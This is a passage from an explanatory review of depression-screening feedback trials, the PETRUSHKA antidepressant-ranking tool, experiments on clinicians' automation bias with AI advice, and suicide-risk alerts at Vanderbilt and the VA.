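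A computer randomly assigned participants to three groups. The 391 people in the no-feedback group saw only a thank-you message. The 393 in the general-feedback group could click through to their result, which mentioned "significant depressive symptoms". They also got advice to see a professional, a link for booking an appointment within two weeks, and short descriptions of depression and its treatment. The 394 in the tailored-feedback group got the same information fitted to their answers, for example with their symptoms listed and treatments matched to their health insurance. The researchers' list of what the feedback contained does not include how often a positive result is wrong.

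Six months later, the average PHQ-9 score had fallen by 3.4 points without feedback, 3.5 points with general feedback and 3.7 points with tailored feedback. Differences this small could easily be chance. The trial was large enough to detect a small benefit, so the result is fairly strong evidence that the feedback did little for depression. *Benefits and harms of internet-based depression screening followed by automated feedback* (Sikorski, 2025) reports that feedback did not get many more people into treatment either. In the no-feedback group, 25% had started psychotherapy or an antidepressant, compared with 29% and 28% in the two feedback groups.

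Scores in the no-feedback group may have fallen partly because people entered the trial on the basis of high scores that day, and high scores tend to drift back towards a person's usual level. Answering the questions may also have had an effect. Sikorski interviewed 26 participants afterwards, and some said the questions had made them notice symptoms they had denied or played down. Because everyone in the trial answered those questions, DISCOVER can measure the effect of adding the result to screening, but not the effect of screening itself.

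People may also have learned little from the result, since 86% already thought before seeing it that they were or might be depressed. About 95% of those offered feedback opened it, but only about a third clicked on a link or information box. Existing beliefs seem to have mattered more than the feedback. Klee, Sikorski and colleagues (2025), in *Do illness beliefs predict uptake of depression treatment after web-based depression screening?*, found that 36% of the people who had believed from the start that they were depressed began treatment, compared with 20% of the others. This is a correlation, and those who were surer may have been more ill, although the link remained after the researchers adjusted for severity.

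The feedback could have had no effect on average because some people benefited and others got worse. Klee, Jaeger and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity in Effects of Automated Results Feedback After Online Depression Screening*, used machine learning to look for such groups among 946 participants and found none. In an exploratory analysis, people with more faith in treatment seemed to do slightly worse with general feedback, which is the opposite of what one would expect and may well be due to chance. Kreis, König and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Feedback After Internet-Based Depression Screening*, found that the feedback had no significant effect on costs or quality of life.

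### False positives and suicidal thoughts

A screening result that does not help people could still harm them, particularly if it is wrong. Sikorski, Löwe and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility using the DISCOVER data in *Potential Harms of Feedback After Web-Based Depression Screening*. Trained interviewers had telephoned participants two to five days after the screening to assess them against the diagnostic criteria for major depression. Of the 820 people reached, 306 (37%) did not meet the criteria, so the positive predictive value was about 63%. In the two feedback groups, more than a third of the people who received a positive result were false positives.

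Critics of online screening had predicted that false positives would lead doctors to diagnose and treat healthy people. The table compares the three groups on this and the trial's other main outcomes.

| Outcome | No feedback | General feedback | Tailored feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score at 6 months | 3.4 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| False positive, diagnosed with depression within 6 months | 11 of 290 | 13 of 263 | 11 of 267 |
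| False positive, treated within 6 months | 24 of 290 | 19 of 263 | 21 of 267 |
| Suicidal thoughts worse at 1 month | 20 of 312 (6.4%) | 37 of 300 (12.3%) | 24 of 297 (8.1%) |
| Suicidal thoughts worse at 6 months | 29 of 309 (9.4%) | 31 of 296 (10.5%) | 39 of 297 (13.1%) |

Wrong diagnosis and unnecessary treatment were about as common without feedback as with it. The researchers calculated these rates out of everyone they had interviewed, including people who were depressed, which makes the rates look low. Of the 306 false positives, 35 (11%) later received a diagnosis and 64 (21%) started treatment. Some of them may have needed it, since therapy and antidepressants also help with anxiety, and the question about diagnosis covered burnout as well as depression.

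The comparison is also imprecise because so few people received a wrong diagnosis. The data are compatible with general feedback doing anything from cutting the risk by about 40% to almost tripling it. These participants had also signed up for a study of wellbeing. People who look for a depression test online may be more willing to take a positive result to a doctor, so wrong diagnoses could be more common among them.

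Worryingly, Sikorski and colleagues found that suicidal thoughts had worsened a month after screening in about 12 in 100 people who got general feedback, compared with 6 in 100 who got none. They counted someone as worse if their answer to the last PHQ-9 question rose by at least one step, for example from "not at all" to "several days". The risk was 1.9 times as high with feedback, and the data are compatible with anything from 1.1 to 3.2 times.

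This difference could be due to chance. The researchers made 16 comparisons between a feedback group and the no-feedback group, and about one in 20 of them would look significant even if feedback had no effect on anything. They had not designed the trial to detect these harms, and they measured suicidal thinking with a single question, which is crude. The difference was smaller in the tailored-feedback group, and in the general-feedback group it had mostly disappeared by six months. It also stopped being significant when the researchers assumed that everyone who dropped out had got worse.

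Still, a clinic should not dismiss this possible harm from general feedback. Sikorski and colleagues chose not to correct for the number of comparisons because they thought missing a real harm would be worse than raising a false alarm. They also cite an observational study in which people searched online for suicide-related terms more often after using screening tools that referred them to in-person care. One possible explanation is that people felt hopeless after learning on their own that they might have a depressive disorder. Nobody has explained why general feedback would have this effect and tailored feedback would not.

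DISCOVER also separates the effect of asking people about suicidal thoughts from the effect of telling them a result. In every group, participants were asked about these thoughts, and those who reported them on more than half the days saw advice to seek help urgently. Any difference between the groups therefore came from being told the result. Earlier research suggests that asking is safe, but the best available test of telling people a result gives weak evidence that it may cause harm.

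When interviewers asked participants six months later, only nine people, fewer than 1%, blamed the trial for a bad experience, and one of the nine had received no feedback. In Sikorski's interviews, some people said they were relieved to have an explanation, while others doubted and rejected the result. Scepticism may have protected some people with false-positive results from harm.

### An envelope before the appointment

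The same research group also tested feedback with patients who were about to see a doctor. Löwe, Scherer and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical effectiveness of patient-targeted feedback following depression screening in general practice*, screened 8,129 people in the waiting rooms of 64 German general practices. They randomly assigned the 1,030 who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 to three groups. In one group nobody received the result, in another only the GP did, and in the third both the GP and the patient did.

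In the study described in *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* (Kreis, König and colleagues, 2026), staff gave the patient and the GP sealed envelopes, and both had time to read the contents before the consultation. The patient's envelope contained the screening result, information about depression, contacts for further help, and advice to mention the result to the GP. The GP's contained recommendations for assessment and treatment and a reminder that a screening result is not a diagnosis. Staff gave neither of them any further guidance.

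After six months, average PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 4.15 points in the group without feedback, by 4.19 when only the GP received feedback, and by 4.91 when both the GP and the patient did. The difference of roughly 0.8 points between the first and last groups could have been due to chance. About a quarter of the patients had dropped out by then. Suicidality did not rise in any group, though the researchers had excluded patients who were acutely suicidal at the start.

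According to Sikorski, patients who received their own result reported better conversations about depression with their GP and were more likely to be offered psychotherapy. Women, people with a previous depression and people without an addiction also seemed to improve more when they got the result, but the overall effect was not significant, so these subgroup findings are only leads for further research. Roy-Byrne, a psychiatrist at the University of Washington, says that screening helps only if patients then receive effective treatment, which depends on the GP's skills and time and on access to specialists.

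An earlier trial in heart clinics, DEPSCREEN-INFO, had more encouraging results. *Depression screening with patient-targeted feedback in cardiology* explains that doctors received the depression result for every patient who screened positive, with a picture of an orange or red traffic light to show severity. Only half the patients received written feedback themselves. *Patient involvement in developing a patient‐targeted feedback intervention after depression screening* reports that this feedback reduced depression severity six months later. Because the doctors knew the result in both groups, the benefit came from telling the patient. The GP trial was meant to repeat this result with a wider range of patients, but it did not clearly succeed.

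### How PETRUSHKA ranks antidepressants

In the German trials, patients learned that they might be depressed and had to work out what to do about it. PETRUSHKA involves people who already have a diagnosis and have agreed with their clinician to try an antidepressant, but still need to choose which one.

Nobody can observe how one patient would have done on every drug, so Ostinelli and colleagues built each prediction from two parts. The first part estimates how severe a person's symptoms will be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, given details such as age, severity, past treatment, other illnesses and other medicines. It is based on the records of 187,757 patients in English general practice who were taking fluoxetine. The second part estimates how much better or worse 15 other antidepressants do than fluoxetine in people with similar characteristics, based on 130 randomised trials with about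 40,000 participants. For example, if the tool predicted a symptom score of 12 on fluoxetine and a 1-point advantage for mirtazapine (both invented figures), it would predict a score of 11 on mirtazapine.

In internal tests, the fluoxetine predictions missed patients' actual scores by an average of 4.56 points. This error matters less for ranking the drugs by effectiveness, because every drug's prediction starts from the same fluoxetine figure and the differences between drugs come from randomised trials.

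The tool predicts in a similar way the chance that the patient will stop each drug within eight weeks and the chance of each of 30 side effects. It then combines effectiveness, the chance of stopping and side effects into a single value between 0 and 1, giving each a third of the weight. The patient's preferences determine how the side-effect third is divided. If she most wants to avoid weight gain, it counts for more within that third, but she cannot make side effects as a whole count for more than effectiveness.

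In the consultation, the process goes like this:

1. The patient answers questionnaires about her background, symptoms and past treatment. The clinician adds other illnesses and medicines, and can exclude drugs that would not suit her.
2. Patient and clinician open the tool on separate devices, in the same room or remotely. The patient chooses whether to give her views on side effects and, if she does, picks the ones she most wants to avoid.
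3. Both see three recommended drugs without their names. Five dots beside each drug show how strongly the tool recommends it, and numbers and bars show the predicted chance of five side effects. The clinician can also see predictions for all 30.
4. They discuss the options and choose one. Only then does the tool reveal the drug's name, along with advice on how to start taking it.

The University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* reports that the tool takes three minutes to use. Hiding the drugs' names stops patients from choosing one by its reputation, but it also stops a patient from saying that her sister did badly on one of the three drugs.

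This display follows the research on risk formats more closely than most, because it shows the absolute risk of each side effect in numbers and a picture. But Ostinelli and colleagues describe nothing on the patient's screen that shows how uncertain the ranking is. They also kept models for individual side effects with an AUC as low as 0.55, barely better than chance, so a percentage that looks personal may be close to the average for everyone on that drug. The list of side effects also leaves out emotional blunting, which matters to many patients.

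### What happened in the PETRUSHKA trial

*A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder* (Cipriani, Fernandes and colleagues, April 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 540 adults at 47 sites to the PETRUSHKA tool or to usual care, in which the clinician chose a drug from experience or guidelines. The main outcome was whether patients stopped the drug within eight weeks for any reason. In the PETRUSHKA group, 41 of 241 patients (17%) stopped, compared with 69 of 252 (27%) in usual care, so the tool kept about 10 more people in every 100 on their first drug. Fewer PETRUSHKA patients stopped because of side effects (9% compared with 16%).

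After eight weeks, symptoms of depression and anxiety were no better in the PETRUSHKA group than in usual care. After 24 weeks they were milder in the PETRUSHKA group, with an average PHQ-9 score of 7.1 compared with 9.2. But only 129 people in each group provided that score, fewer than half of those randomised. If patients who were doing badly were more likely to drop out of one group than the other, the trial could have overestimated or underestimated the difference. Cipriani and colleagues write that the missing data limit the validity of the results.

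Patients also rated their own symptoms, and they knew which group they were in. The trial included observer-rated scales, but Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports no differences on secondary measures beyond patients' ratings of symptoms and quality of life. The improvement at 24 weeks therefore seems to be based on patients' own reports.

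The benefit was in primary care, where 36 of 226 patients using the tool stopped their drug, compared with 66 of 234 in usual care. The tool made no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients. According to Psychiatric Times, Gregory Simon suggests in an editorial published with the trial that this is because psychiatrists have more experience with antidepressants, especially newer ones, and because patients who seek out a specialist may be more determined to continue.

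Both explanations are plausible, but the difference may also be due to chance. Subtracting the primary care patients from the totals leaves only 33 people whom psychiatrists treated. Five of the 15 in the tool group stopped the drug, compared with three of the 18 in the other group. These groups are too small to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists' patients, so a psychiatric clinic considering PETRUSHKA has almost no evidence from similar clinics.

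### Three possible reasons for the benefit

In the trial, patients who used the prediction tool did better than patients who did not, but it is much less clear that the prediction was responsible. The University of Oxford describes the trial as the first to show that a clinical prediction tool in mental health is effective.

The most common choices with PETRUSHKA were mirtazapine, escitalopram and vortioxetine, while clinicians in usual care mostly prescribed sertraline, citalopram and fluoxetine. The tool may have matched people to drugs that suited them, but this difference doesn't show that the individual matching worked. If the first three drugs are easier for most people to tolerate, a printed list of them might have had the same effect.

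The conversation itself may also have helped, regardless of the ranking. Patients said which side effects they wanted to avoid, saw numbers for the likely ones, and helped choose the drug. Someone who chose a drug knowing it could cause nausea may put up with nausea for longer. Gratzer, a psychiatrist who reviewed the trial, asks whether its main lesson is the familiar one that patients do better when they have more say.

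Neither patients nor clinicians were blinded. Patients knew that a sophisticated tool had chosen their drug, which may have raised their hopes and made them more willing to keep taking it. Patients decide whether to stop a drug, so their expectations can easily affect this outcome.

Andrea Cipriani, who led the trial, accepts that it cannot separate the effect of better matching from that of shared decision-making. In HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD*, Cipriani mentions a factorial trial as one way to do so and plans a double-blind design for the next study. A factorial trial would have four groups. Clinicians would ask only half the patients about side effects, and some patients in each half would get the individual ranking.

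Gratzer notes that the researchers had ruled out a double-blind trial the first time on ethical grounds, because a placebo tool would have recommended drugs at random and might have harmed people. A comparison tool that ranked drugs by their average results in earlier trials would avoid that problem and look the same to patients and clinicians, so any remaining difference would be due to the individual predictions.

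Simon's editorial, *Picking antidepressants—patient preferences beat biomarkers*, contrasts PETRUSHKA with decades of failed attempts to predict responses from clinical subtypes, genes and brain scans, although Blake and Hines (2026) have since reported a possible longer-term benefit from gene-guided prescribing. The title credits preferences, which goes beyond what the trial can show. Simon's practical argument is stronger, because asking patients what they prefer costs little and hardly delays treatment. A clinic can reasonably try a three-minute conversation without knowing which part of the intervention worked.

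Clinicians need to know that the predictions are good before telling patients so. Cipriani warns in an interview with HCPLive (2026) that people should not automatically trust any such model, because it may work less well for patients unlike those it learned from. PETRUSHKA's starting estimates come from England, but the trial also took place in Brazil and Canada. A clinician can truthfully say, "In a trial, people who chose their antidepressant this way were more likely to stay on it," but has no good evidence for saying, "The program knows which drug will work for you."

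### With and without a conversation

Together, the two trials suggest that an output helps when patient and clinician discuss it and does little when a patient reads it alone. In PETRUSHKA, patient and clinician used the output to make a decision within minutes. The DISCOVER participants had to find a professional, book an appointment and bring up the subject themselves. The possible rise in suicidal thoughts appeared online, where nobody was there to answer questions, and not in the general practices, where the patient was about to see a doctor. Sikorski suggests that in a clinic someone can respond at once to distress about a result.

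The DISCOVER and PETRUSHKA trials differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why their results differed. DISCOVER participants had no current diagnosis and had not asked for help, while PETRUSHKA patients had already agreed to take a drug. DISCOVER showed participants a flag that might be wrong, whereas PETRUSHKA offered a choice of three reasonable treatments, so a patient given a poor ranking would still get an antidepressant. DISCOVER measured depression, and PETRUSHKA mainly measured whether people kept taking their medicine. PETRUSHKA would also have found no benefit if it had used DISCOVER's main outcome, measured at eight weeks.

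The GP trial also suggests that it is not enough for patients to see a doctor straight after reading their result. Its patients did so, and the result still made no clear difference to their depression. Perhaps many of them never mentioned it, or the GPs had no time to discuss it. An appointment does not ensure that patient and doctor discuss the result, whereas PETRUSHKA makes that discussion part of using the tool.

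None of the trials gave patients a suicide-risk estimate, so they offer only indirect guidance for a suicide-risk model. If Anna's clinic posted her flag in the patient portal, it would be doing something similar to DISCOVER, but with a much less reliable output. About 63 in 100 positive results in DISCOVER were correct, while only about 5 in 100 flagged visits like hers are followed by an attempt or other self-harm. A clinician who told her about the flag in person could explain that most flagged visits are not followed by self-harm.

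Sikorski proposes offering guidance by telephone or chat immediately after a positive online result. Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone their result in the same way, randomly assigning only some people to receive the guidance, and measuring suicidal thoughts within days and again after a month. They could also tell half of each group how often a positive result is wrong, which neither DISCOVER nor PETRUSHKA tried.

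## Experiments with clinicians: how model outputs change their decisions

The slides that Perfalk and colleagues showed to Danish patients ended with the statement that health professionals always make the final decision. This is true in the sense that a clinician signs the prescription, but patients may well take it to mean that a clinician will notice if the program is wrong. Researchers can test whether clinicians do notice by giving them a mixture of right and wrong outputs and comparing their decisions with the ones they make without the program.

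*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) defines appropriate reliance as accepting a program's correct advice and rejecting its incorrect advice. The usual failure is automation bias, a term from aviation research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines it as accepting an automated recommendation while disregarding evidence against it.

### Wrong advice about antidepressants

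The main psychiatric test is *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021). Its 220 participants all prescribed antidepressants in the United States, and 195 worked in psychiatry. Each read short descriptions of 17 invented patients with depression and chose a drug for each patient. Five descriptions came without advice, and the other 12 came with a ranked list of five drugs, supposedly from a machine-learning model. The researchers had made up the lists, and in a third of them the top drug was a poor choice. One list recommended venlafaxine for a patient whose high blood pressure had damaged the heart.

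Five experts had already scored 24 antidepressants for each patient as 1 (best), 0.5 (fair) or 0 (worst), and participants received the score of the drug they chose. Without advice, participants averaged 0.357. The table shows their average scores with advice, by type of explanation.

| Explanation shown with the advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A bare statement that the advice used diagnosis codes | 0.357 | 0.311 |
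| Four items from the patient's history that counted most | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules of thumb, such as a sedating drug for insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All advice | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Wrong advice lowered scores by about a sixth, while the small gain from correct advice could be due to chance. Across all the advice, clinicians scored almost exactly what they scored alone. Someone who had picked the top drug every time would have scored 0.667. So the clinicians ignored most of the correct advice, and the wrong advice still led them to worse choices.

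The score was lowest with the four-item list, the kind of explanation patients say they want. The drop from 0.357 to 0.262 was statistically significant, but the experiment does not establish that this explanation did more harm than the others or than wrong advice alone.

Clinicians felt equally confident whether they had correct advice, wrong advice or none, with averages between 3.62 and 3.67 out of 5. A patient who asks "Are you sure?" would therefore learn little about whether a program had misled her doctor. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, and those who knew most about it chose it 5% of the time. Accuracy still fell slightly as familiarity rose, and the clinicians who knew most rated the advice as more helpful even though they followed it less.

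The experiment has some weaknesses. Even without advice, the average choice scored below "fair". All five experts came from the north-eastern United States, so some of the low scores may reflect different prescribing habits rather than mistakes. Jacobs and colleagues also told participants that each recommendation came from a different model, which prevented them from learning how reliable the advice was. A clinician who uses one tool for a year might do better or might stop checking its advice.

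### What psychiatrists think of the advice

A Canadian experiment measured psychiatrists' opinions of AI advice but not their decisions. The 83 participants, most of them still in training, read notes from four appointments with a fictional woman with depression. Each note came with a summary and a treatment recommendation. All participants saw the same summaries and recommendations, but half believed that AI had produced them and half believed that the woman's psychiatrist had.

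Participants rated the summaries an average of 3.07 out of 5 when they thought AI had written them and 3.48 when they thought the psychiatrist had. They also rated correct recommendations lower when they attributed them to AI (3.13) than to the psychiatrist (3.61). They rated incorrect recommendations poorly whether they attributed them to AI (1.75) or the psychiatrist (1.86). The preference for the psychiatrist may not be purely prejudice against software, since a treating psychiatrist would know the patient.

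The psychiatrists rated wrong recommendations much lower, but this doesn't show that such recommendations would leave their decisions unaffected. Clinicians in the antidepressant experiment also rated wrong advice as less helpful, yet they chose worse drugs after seeing it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), a sleep medicine study, describes earlier research in which clinicians also said they doubted AI advice but relied on it anyway. A psychiatrist who tells Anna "I take these programs with a pinch of salt" may be sincere and still rely on them more than they realize.

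The psychiatrists were much worse at marking down poor summaries, which they rated 2.95 on average, compared with 3.60 for good ones. One poor summary left out the patient's side effects and serious stresses in her life. Readers can check a recommendation against the guidelines they know, but they have to go back to the full note to catch an omission.

### Explanations that do not expose the mistake

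Showing clinicians the reasons behind an output could help them reject it when the reasons are bad. The best-known test of this, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, concerned acute respiratory failure, a dangerous loss of lung function. The participants came from hospitals in 13 American states, according to AHRQ's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a government summary. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith's account of the study for the University of Michigan, reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients from real case descriptions. Half also saw a heat map marking the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

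Clinicians alone were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 when it came with a heat map. Deliberately biased models, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points. The heat maps should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted features unrelated to pneumonia, such as low bone density. But *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw the heat maps.

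More recent studies also mostly find that explanations add little. In an experiment that *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates among the more reliable, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone and 87.7% with AI. Adding an explanation raised accuracy to 88.5%, a gain that could be due to chance. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (November 2026) concludes that nearly every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect. It also describes experiments on skin diagnoses in which explanations made laypeople more likely to follow the AI uncritically, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. If that holds in psychiatry, an explanation would be an even weaker safeguard for Anna than for her clinician.

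Some experiments do favour explanations. The sleep study cites one in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to particular features of the image than with comparisons to typical cases, and another in which less experienced clinicians benefited most. Readers may want to check whether such experiments included wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* found a benefit but included no wrong advice, so it cannot show that explanations help clinicians catch errors.

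*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), psychiatry's newest study of explanations, examined which ones clinicians find easy to follow. Its program reads transcripts of interviews with people aged 12 to 30 and classifies each person as at high risk of psychosis or not. The classification is meant to match the category that trained interviewers had assigned, not to predict who later becomes psychotic. The program was right about 91% of the time, but 84% of the transcripts came from people in the high-risk category, so always answering "high risk" would have been right about 84% of the time.

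Fong and colleagues asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate seven ways of explaining a program's result, from 1 (not interpretable) to 5 (very interpretable). A chart of the individual words that most affected the result, the standard format for such programs, scored 2.18, and a chart grouped by symptom scored 3.71. A symptom chart with a short written account, including a quotation from the patient, scored highest, at 4.32, though the other written formats did about as well.

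These are self-ratings, and nobody asked the raters to work out why the program had reached a result or to spot a wrong one. The questionnaire had also called the program "very exciting" and mentioned its accuracy of over 90%. In comments afterwards, one rater was unsure about something as basic as whether the program had used the whole transcript or only a summary.

A second AI model writes the narrative accounts, and an automated check found that about 7% of their statements contradicted the source. The accounts the raters preferred can therefore be wrong even when the prediction is right, and the Canadian experiment suggests that psychiatrists have trouble spotting faulty summaries.

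### Hiding wrong outputs, or adjusting them

If explanations do not protect clinicians from wrong outputs, a program could hide the outputs that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the Michigan team's test of this idea. The team gave 259 clinicians in nine states descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, which can have up to three causes at once, each with its own treatment. One group saw every prediction, including wrong ones. In the other group, the message "the model defers to you" replaced the wrong predictions and a few correct ones.

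| Decisions where the prediction was wrong or withheld | Correct | Unnecessary treatment | Missed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Clinician sees the prediction | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Program withholds the prediction | 55% | 41% | 42% |

The 12-point fall in the second row closely matches the 2023 result and helps confirm it, though both results come from the same team and concern the same illness. Accuracy fell by 10 points among physicians and by 18 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers did not design the study to compare these groups, but the difference matters to clinics because the staff who follow up suicide flags are often not physicians.

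Withholding predictions removed the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a withheld prediction gave no information about the patient, but many still seem to have read it as a sign that nothing was wrong. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls this an omission error, in which a professional does not act because the AI gave no prompt. A suicide model with a cut-off at the 95th percentile gives no prompt for about 19 in 20 visits. If clinicians become less alert when there is no prompt, this could harm unflagged patients, who account for half or more of the attempts in most studies. None of these experiments measured this effect for suicide.

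A trial from late 2025 had more hopeful results. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 American critical care physicians chose treatments for six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An expert panel had rated every possible combination of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Always following the AI's single recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw that recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI advice, though this difference could be due to chance.

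The physicians moved towards the recommended treatment about equally often whether it was good or poor, which looks like automation bias. But when the recommendation was poor, they also tended to choose a treatment close to it, such as a little more fluid, and these nearby choices were often optimal. Several said the advice made them think again about the case, and one felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

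The two other formats, a list of two or three options to consider and a list of options to avoid, did no better than no advice. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected these formats to protect physicians' independence. Some physicians found it frustrating to receive conflicting options with similar confidence. PETRUSHKA also offers several options, but the patient's preferences help decide between them.

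This result complicates the earlier findings but does not overturn them. Good clinicians can recover from bad advice when they can move to a nearby treatment, such as a slightly different dose. This is harder when they are choosing between two antidepressants. A suicide flag falls somewhere between these cases, since a clinician can respond with one extra question or a full assessment.

All of these experiments used written cases. The participants knew they were in a study, and nobody's health depended on the answers.

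### A pop-up or an icon

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) is the only trial here with real patients. It tested whether clinicians act on a suicide-risk model at Vanderbilt's neurology clinics, which did not have routine suicide screening at all sites. At check-in, the model calculated each patient's risk of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. It flagged the 596 of 7,732 visits with an output of 2% or more.

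A computer randomly assigned each flagged visit to one of two alerts. One was a window that popped up on the clinician's screen. The other showed the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a side panel, and the clinician had to move the cursor over them to see more.

| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Side panel (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

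In the same clinics a year earlier, 8% of comparable visits had an assessment in the notes. The pop-up therefore seems to have raised the rate, although this comparison was not randomised. The side panel had no visible effect. A clinic that uses such a panel could truthfully tell patients that a program checks their records for suicide risk, but patients would be wrong to assume that anyone acts on the result.

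Clinicians who saw the pop-up still chose not to assess the patient in 58% of visits, so they were making their own decisions. The trial cannot show whether those decisions were good, because that would require knowing which patients were truly at risk. Researchers recorded no suicide attempts, suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admissions in either group during the following 30 days.

The model's average output was just over 3%, so about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide if the probabilities had been right, but Vanderbilt's records contained no attempts. Assessments cannot have prevented them all, because hardly anyone in the side-panel group had one. Some attempts may be missing from the records, and the probabilities may also have been far too high for neurology patients. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* reports that about one person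 in five in the model's original training sample had attempted suicide. Training on such a sample inflates the outputs unless the developers correct for it. A neurologist who told one of these patients "your risk is 3%" would probably have overstated it.

Walsh and colleagues did not design the Vanderbilt trial to detect an effect on suicide attempts, and they had no randomised group without alerts. Their outcomes also did not include patients' experience. An ethics board waived patients' consent, partly because asking for it might have prompted a conversation about suicide and hidden the alert's effect. Any study of disclosure faces this practical obstacle, because telling a patient about a suicide model already changes the appointment. Stumbo and colleagues designed a trial for three health systems with fatal and non-fatal suicide attempts as its main outcome, so it could answer the question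 about attempts that the Vanderbilt trial left open.

### Working rules, tested and untested

A clinician who has read these experiments can tell patients something more exact than "I make the final decision". For example, "I decide, but the program's result can influence me, so I check it in these ways" would be truthful if the clinician does check. The table lists the rules the results support and how strong that support is.

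| Rule | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Form a view before seeing the output | Helped in earlier experiments; *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong advice still swayed people | Tested outside psychiatry, partial protection |
| Do not count on an explanation to reveal an error | Jacobs and colleagues; Malcom and Smith | Tested in and outside psychiatry |
| Treat a recommendation as a draft to adjust | Sivaraman and colleagues | Observed in one experiment outside psychiatry |
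| Assess unflagged patients as carefully as before | Jabbour and colleagues showed the danger of a missing output | Danger tested, rule untested |
| Check the inputs with the patient | Only indirect | Reasonable |
| Record why you agreed or disagreed | None | Reasonable |

Forming a view before seeing the model's output has the best evidence of any rule that a clinician can apply alone. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites earlier research in which making people think before they accepted advice reduced over-reliance, though it also made the tools less pleasant to use. The rule does not fully protect against wrong advice. In the radiography study, participants interpreted each image, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answer. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, or by 9.6 among students. The losses might have been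 larger if participants had not interpreted the images first. In a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists received an AI suggestion with each image, and wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% even among the most experienced. However, the two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole gap to when participants saw the AI's output.

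A psychiatrist using a depression screener or a tool that lists antidepressants can follow this rule by writing down an impression or a first-choice drug before opening the tool. A suicide flag appears before the clinician can do this, but the clinic could hide the probability and contributing factors until the clinician has finished the assessment and recorded a judgement. Nobody has tested this arrangement.

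Checking the inputs means asking the patient whether the facts the model used are true and what it lacks. In the antidepressant experiment, a clinician who asked about heart problems would have had good reason to reject venlafaxine. Anna's clinician could find a wrong diagnosis in her record and would learn that she lost her job. There is indirect evidence that this check helps. Walsh and colleagues report that, in earlier work, the Vanderbilt model and face-to-face screening together predicted risk better than either alone. Going through the inputs with Anna also requires telling her that a program used them.

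If clinicians recorded why they agreed or disagreed with the model, a clinic could find out how often its staff override it and whether they are right to. Clinicians may not make the effort. The Vanderbilt alert had a comment box, which clinicians used in 7% of visits. Only a little over half of the clinicians who chose to assess a patient left an assessment in the notes. Recording reasons could also benefit patients, because a clinic that has to keep a mistaken alert on the record could at least keep the clinician's reason for rejecting it alongside the alert.

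## Programmes in use: what happens after a suicide-risk model flags a patient

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a suicide-risk model since 2017, longer than any other American health system, to choose which patients its staff should contact each month. The programme, REACH VET, provides the best evidence of what clinicians tell patients about a flag in routine care.

### One veteran in a thousand

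Each month, VA staff run the model on the records of everyone who has used a VA hospital or clinic in the past two years, about six million people. The programme then lists the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest outputs, roughly 6,500 veterans nationwide. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), an audit for Congress, found between 16 and 46 names on the June 2021 lists at the seven facilities it examined. Because each facility ranks only its own patients, a veteran with the same predicted probability could be on the list at one hospital but not at another. Anna, at the 96th percentile, would be far below the cutoff at any of them.

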